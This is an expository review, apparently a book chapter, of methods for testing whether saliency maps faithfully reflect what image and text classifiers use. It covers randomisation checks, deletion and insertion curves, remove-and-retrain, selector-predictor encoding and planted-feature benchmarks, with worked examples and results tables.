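For one alternative task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete ones. Given a complete digit, guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. For another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. On the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

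They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached 77% accuracy, and its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a pretrained network that had not learned this task highlighted both photographs.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but a map of the left half of a picture is easy to tell from a map of the whole. The experiments do not overturn the result for any particular application, such as the nearly unchanged maps of bone X-rays described earlier. That network may well use the bones, so its map could be right, but the map is not evidence that it does.

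As Yona and Greenfeld conclude, the revised test is also easier to pass, since a method needs to respond to training on only some of the tasks. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either, and it may be too weak to distinguish between most existing methods.

### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) asked whether the results for images carry over to language. They ran cascades on an Inception network and on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences from film reviews. For each model, they computed integrated gradients with and without the final step of multiplying by the difference between input and baseline.

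On images, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third stage of the cascade onwards, and SSIM was about half as high as with it. On text, the maps became dissimilar with or without it, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

The difference comes from how images and words enter the network. In an image, black pixels have a value of zero, which preserves the outline, as described earlier. BERT represents each word as hundreds of positive and negative numbers. Integrated gradients scores each number, and the researchers add these scores to get one score for the word. With random weights, the positive and negative scores largely cancel, so no word stands out the way a white stroke does on a black background.

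Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. That conclusion depends partly on their choice of measures, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also calculated rank correlations, which were close to zero for both. Their advice to compare a map with and without multiplying it by the input is still sound, because the comparison shows how much of the map's structure comes from the input alone.

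### Complexity in place of similarity

Hedström and colleagues' second repair avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. They reasoned that the map of a completely random network should be more disordered than that of a trained one. To measure disorder, they sort a map's scores into 100 bins and compute the entropy $H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. The test score is the relative increase:

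$$q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose there are only four bins, and the trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another. Its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over all four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. A map of random numbers is equally disordered before and after randomisation, so its $q$ is close to zero even though the two maps are unrelated.

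They tested ten saliency methods and a map of random numbers on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet images, and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient methods. No method was consistently best. The random map ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but not always last. LRP with the ε rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, each ranked below it by small margins in some settings.

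A ranking that can place random numbers above Grad-CAM is hard to rely on. The entropy also doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved every high score from the dog to the cat without changing how many there were, $q$ would be zero. A faithful method could behave this way, and the test would not distinguish it from random noise.

Hedström and colleagues compared the three versions of the test by checking whether each gave stable results after minor disturbances to the images or weights and different results after severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. One of the two repaired versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of network, image collection and saliency methods, but the margins were small. The average scores were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 with averaged maps and 0.65 with entropy. Many of the individual differences were within the variation between repeated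 runs.

### A yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues accept the premise of the test, but conclude that the similarity score can only show whether randomisation affected a map, and cannot be used to rank two methods that both pass. The version they published in 2023 warns against using the test as a primary criterion for choosing a method. Hedström and colleagues also treat the test as a yes-or-no check. By that standard, all ten methods they tested passed, including guided backpropagation, because every method's maps changed to some extent.

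A yes-or-no check needs a rule for how much change counts. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, proposed one for tests that randomise a single layer at a time. They count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, a threshold taken from research on when people see two images as practically identical. For a whole dataset, they average one minus SSIM over all layers and images and require that average to be at least 0.01.

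This rule is lenient. In a network with ten layers, a method would reach the required average if randomising one layer lowered SSIM to 0.90 and randomising the other nine changed nothing. SplitLRP would also count as changed because its SSIM fell to about 0.5, even though the order of its pixels stayed almost the same. Sriram and Conati do allow researchers to restrict the test to critical layers, which is an improvement because a faithful map need not change when a robust layer receives random weights.

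Software has made the test easy to run but also easy to misread. *xai_evals* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes both the original test and the version with averaged maps. It describes a low score as a sign that the explanation is stable, and a high score as a sign that it is sensitive to changes in the pixels. But the test changes the model's weights and leaves the pixels unchanged, and a method passes when the similarity between its explanations before and after that change is low.

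Sarpong and Commey use the test more cautiously in their checklist for researchers who publish saliency maps. They ask researchers to report the result of at least one randomisation test and, separately, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They advise against strong claims about a model's reasoning if the method is largely insensitive to the weights, but do not ask researchers to prefer the method whose maps change most.

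On this reading, small differences in the scores mean little. In the results from *Playing the Network Backward* given earlier, integrated gradients maps of VGG-16 changed somewhat more than maps from LRP's ε rule. This gap could come from noise or from structure that should survive randomisation, so it is not evidence that integrated gradients describes VGG-16 more faithfully.

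## When can accuracy serve as evidence of what a model uses?

A randomisation test changes a network's weights but not its inputs. Researchers can also change the inputs or the training data and measure the effect on accuracy. They can learn more about which pixels a network uses by comparing two accuracy figures than by looking at one. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when a researcher hides one region of every image and changes nothing else, hiding the region caused the fall. But the network may have needed the region, or it may be less accurate on images with a hole in them.

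### Removing features from a fixed model

The design that needs the least computation keeps the trained model and removes parts of the input in order of saliency score, highest first. A deletion curve plots accuracy, or the probability of the class the model first predicted, as these parts are removed. If the saliency map is faithful, the curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve plots the same measure as parts are added back to an empty input in the same order, and for a faithful map it should rise quickly.

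Two related measures judge a selection $R$, such as the two highest-scoring words in a text. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full text, $p(x_{\setminus R})$ for its probability after deleting $R$, and $p(x_R)$ for its probability when only $R$ remains:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction weakens when the selected words are removed. Low sufficiency means that the selected words alone nearly preserve the prediction, so a lower value is better despite the name. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" differently, for a test that removes the *lowest*-scoring pixels, where a small effect is a good result.

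Such measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four inputs, which we can think of as four words. Rescaled to probabilities, the model's outputs are:

| Words left in the text | 1234 | 234 | 134 | 124 | 123 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 34 | one or none |
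|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

They compare three saliency maps and select the two highest-scoring words from each. In this example, their third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between a word's score and the drop in probability when only that word is removed.

| Map | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Selection | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
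|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 |
| V | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.064 |
| W | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.070 |

Map U scores best on infidelity, V on sufficiency and W on comprehensiveness. The best map also differs between the deletion and insertion curves. Averaged over five points, the deletion curve is lowest for U (0.34, against 0.42 for V and 0.39 for W), while the insertion curve is highest for V (0.46, against 0.40 for U and 0.43 for W).

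These numbers contain no measurement errors. Removing word 1 has the largest effect of any single-word removal, and U shows this exactly, but words 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others. A map can therefore be right about single words but a poor guide to which pair supports the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a map does not amount to a definite claim until someone says what its scores are supposed to mean, and that researchers must justify a test by that claim.

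In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a lender using them to choose two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries.

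Correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If that entry were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But scoring each factor by its individual effect can miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues identify what a lender would have to defend, but they do not choose a test.

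### Unnatural inputs

Removal tests on a fixed model have a more basic problem, since a text with missing words or a photograph with blank patches is unlike anything the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 76.68% accuracy, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

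Training on damaged images recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points of accuracy that the original network had lost. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network could not use it. A deletion curve may therefore be steep only because the filled-in pixels disrupt the network.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* and showed how much the results depend on the filling. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and tested it on 116, where its accuracy was only 57%. They point out that a saliency map should still be faithful to the model even when the model's accuracy is low.

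Image patches were deleted in steps of 5%, and the gaps were filled in different ways. The black filling and the white filling were both outside the range of intensities in the test scans. A third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. Attention masking needs no filling, because it stops the transformer from using the deleted patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients first.

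| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, all the saliency methods came within about 0.01 of random scores, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. The same HiResCAM maps beat random scores by almost 0.1 with attention masking. The black patches apparently disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered which patches were blacked out.

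Poolpol and colleagues stress that the methods' ranking depends on the filling. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. There is much stronger evidence that black filling fails to separate good maps from random ones.

Deletion and insertion also gave different results for Grad-SAM. With attention masking, it was clearly better than random scores on deletion, but on insertion it scored 0.525, compared with 0.505 for random scores (higher is better), and the intervals overlapped. So the kind of disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues constructed also occurs on real scans. Attention masking is probably the best of the four options, but it works only for transformers, and a model may still behave oddly when much of a scan is missing.

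Wu and colleagues found a similar failure on ordinary photographs, where common removal measures could not distinguish some leading explanation methods for vision transformers from random scores. They blame cumulative removal, which reaches the lowest-scoring pixels only after removing all the others. Their alternative, SaCo, groups pixels by score, replaces one group at a time and compares the effects for every pair of groups. If the higher-scoring group has at least as large an effect, the difference between the two groups' scores counts in the map's favour; otherwise it counts against the map.

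For example, suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. SaCo adds the score differences for the pairs in the right order, (6, 3) and (6, 1), and subtracts the difference for (3, 1), which is in the wrong order. It then divides the total by the sum of all three differences, which gives $(3 + 5 - 2)/10 = 0.6$ on a scale from −1 to 1.

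SaCo's rankings correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the existing measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. This shows that SaCo measures something different. Wu and colleagues interpret the difference as an aspect of faithfulness that the other measures miss, which is possible, but the low correlation alone cannot establish it. SaCo also fills the gaps with an average value and keeps the model fixed, so unnatural inputs can distort its results.

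### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. Because these networks are trained on images with the same filling, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information. By this standard, a better map produces a larger drop in accuracy.

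The ROAR experiments used three image collections (ImageNet, food photographs and bird photographs) and compared the saliency methods with two controls that ignore the network: random scores and an edge filter. For gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps, removing the highest-ranked pixels harmed accuracy less than removing random pixels, on all three collections and at every level of removal. The three methods also did no better than the edge filter.

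SmoothGrad also did worse than random scores, but two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring the scores of a single map helped only slightly. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image, but they could not explain the size of the improvement.

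A fall in accuracy under ROAR is evidence about the original network. If that network did not use any of the removed pixels, a new network with the same architecture could compute the same function and match its accuracy. So unless the new network was trained badly, the original must have used at least some of those pixels. This is a modest conclusion, since removing random pixels also lowers accuracy.

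If accuracy does not drop after retraining, we can conclude much less about what the original model used. In the earlier example, the model used only the first of two matching thermometers, so a correct map marks only thermometer 1. After thermometer 1 is removed, a retrained model can switch to thermometer 2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible result under ROAR. A map that wrongly marks both thermometers gets the best result, because removing both leaves the retrained model with nothing to use.

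Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features. They suggest removing more and more of the input and looking for the point where accuracy suddenly drops because the last copy is gone. Such a drop can show that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original model used.

Their own demonstration of ROAR illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

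$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ and the 16 entries of $\epsilon$ are drawn at random for each example. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, and $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed the ranking to be bad.

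But the original model did use those 12 features. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and a linear model can subtract some of it by comparing them. Working out the best weights gives

$$w_j \propto a_j - d_j\,\frac{d \cdot a}{0.01 + \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

For an uninformative feature, $a_j$ is zero but the second term generally is not. Removing such features from the fixed model disrupts its noise correction, so its accuracy depends on them. A retrained model can correct for the noise using the four remaining features. The test without retraining therefore gave a correct result about which features the fixed model uses, while ROAR correctly showed which features carry information about the label.

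*GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction in passing when it describes ROAR as mainly an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) give a practical example in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained networks to produce masks that keep the informative parts of an image and hide the rest. One network learned its masks for a single fixed classifier. Another learned them for a changing pool of classifiers, so that it would find every region that *any* classifier might use.

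Under ROAR, masks made for the whole pool of classifiers removed more useful information than masks made for the fixed classifier. Yet Phang and colleagues say that masks made for a pool may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. ROAR therefore gave a better score to the masks that were less specific to the network they were supposed to explain.

Smooth maps have an advantage as well. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can often guess a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a large missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 held until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's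 own method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this observation into a general objection. Blurring a finished map requires no access to the model, so it cannot add information about the model, a principle known as the data processing inequality. But such processing often improved ROAR scores on three image collections, and blurrier maps tended to score better. The same pattern appeared with ROAD, a variant of the test designed to fill gaps more naturally. Song and colleagues conclude that a higher ROAR ranking is not, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

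### Selections that encode the answer

Another design measures how accurately a model predicts from the selected features alone. A model that sees only five words of a review and still labels it correctly has probably received informative words, unless the same training process produced both the selection and the model that reads it.

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. The two networks could learn a code in which the selector keeps a pixel in one corner when the image shows a 3 and the pixel next to it when the image shows a 7. The predictor can then identify the digit from the pixel's position and ignore its brightness. With words, the selector might keep "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones.

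In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that this is the best strategy for such a pair in a common case. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalises large selections, the best solution never selects more than one feature per input. When they set L2X, an existing method of this type, to select one pixel from each MNIST digit, it reached 96.0% accuracy.

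To detect such codes, the researchers built a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. It learns to predict labels from random selections that keep each feature with 50% probability. Random selections contain no code, so the evaluator must learn from the feature values. The researchers then give it the pixels that a selector chose. They also trained REAL-X, a selector whose predictor also learns from random selections, and BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. INVASE is another existing method.

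| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network that sees the whole image reaches 97.8% accuracy. L2X came closest to that figure with its own predictor, but an independent reader using L2X's selections did little better than guessing.

Two features of this comparison bias it towards the conclusion. EVAL-X was trained on random selections of about half of an image's 784 pixels, so it almost never received just one pixel, and some of its failure may come from unfamiliar input. REAL-X also has an advantage, because its predictor was trained in the same way as the evaluator. Still, nobody could identify a handwritten digit from one pixel, so L2X's 96.0% accuracy can hardly have come from the pixel's brightness.

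The differences were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor, close to the 78.0% of a network that saw the full X-ray, but only 54.0% accurate with EVAL-X, when guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. This confirms that REAL-X's selections were medically informative, and so plausible, but it does not show that a particular network relies on those regions.

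A selector can also leave out a feature that affects every prediction. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which the sign of feature 11 decides which of two formulas determines the label. The selector can read feature 11 itself and select only the features in the relevant formula, so that the predictor can infer from the selection which formula to use. In one version of the data, INVASE with its own predictor was slightly more accurate than REAL-X (71.3% against 70.1%), although INVASE selected feature 11 for only 41.1% of the examples and REAL-X selected it for all of them.

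Jethani and colleagues point out that ROAR is vulnerable to the same problem, because the retrained network can learn any code contained in the pattern of removed pixels. This may partly explain why some maps do worse than random under ROAR. If a map marks the outline of a dog, filling those pixels with grey leaves a grey outline of a dog, which the retrained network can learn to recognise.

### Planting the features

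Accuracy is strong evidence of what a model uses when researchers control the data so that only one feature predicts the label. Suppose a researcher labels many photographs 0 or 1 by tossing a coin for each, then stamps a small mark on every photograph labeled 1. Nothing else in the photographs is related to the labels, so a network that ignores the mark will be right about half the time on new photographs.

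Let $q$ be the share of photographs for which the network answers 1 with the mark and 0 without it, and $r$ the share for which it does the opposite. For the rest, the mark makes no difference, and the network is right half the time on average. Apart from chance variation in the test sample,

$$\text{Acc} = q + \frac{1 - q - r}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2\,\text{Acc} - 1 + r \;\ge\; 2\,\text{Acc} - 1$$

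If the network is 95% accurate, the mark must decide its answer on at least 90% of the photographs. Researchers can establish this without a saliency map, so they can use this result to grade saliency maps. A map that doesn't highlight the mark is wrong about most of these predictions, even if it looks sensible.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, extended the idea to rules that involve several features. They describe a 2022 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues as complementary because it concerns models that rely on a single artificial feature. Their own images are 64 by 64 pixels, with objects placed at random on a black background. Each image has an A, a B or no letter, and may also have a large box, a small box or both, which gives 12 combinations.

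In one task, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. A network that checks only for the large box would be right on nine of the 12 combinations, so an overall accuracy of 75% would be weak evidence that a network uses both boxes. Any rule about which objects are present, except the correct one, gets at least one combination wrong, so Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on each combination separately and found it near-perfect on all of them. Ordinary data rarely allow this check because some combinations never occur, just as the hospital's records never contained two different thermometer readings.

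They trained networks on two simple rules, which depend on one object, and five complex rules, which depend on several. They measured what share of a saliency map's total score fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. For the simple rules, most saliency methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Even for the methods that passed, the share on the relevant object fell when irrelevant objects were in the picture, though the network's rule was the same.

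For the complex rules, the share fell for every method. Only one version of LRP, on one rule, succeeded on all the combinations it was tested on. In many cases, the irrelevant objects received more of the total score than the relevant ones. The results were similar for two larger architectures, AlexNet and VGG16.

This grading may be a little harsh, because near-perfect accuracy fixes which class the network predicts but not its logits. The letter might slightly raise or lower a logit without changing the predicted class, and a faithful map of that logit would give the letter a small score. It is harder to defend a map that gives most of its score to objects that never change the prediction.

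Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks had to follow the same rules about the letter and boxes, but the maps got worse. In the worst combinations, every method fell far short of the halfway mark, even for the simple rules. Kim and colleagues suggest treating results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit for more realistic images. That is reasonable, although letters and boxes pasted onto photographs are still very different from the overlapping cues in a medical scan.

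Integrated gradients, one of the better methods in these experiments, highlighted practically every object in the image under all seven rules. Kim and colleagues could see the mistake because they knew which rule each network followed. A doctor or engineer with an ordinary network would be using the map to find out the rule, but the map would look much the same whichever rule the network had learned.
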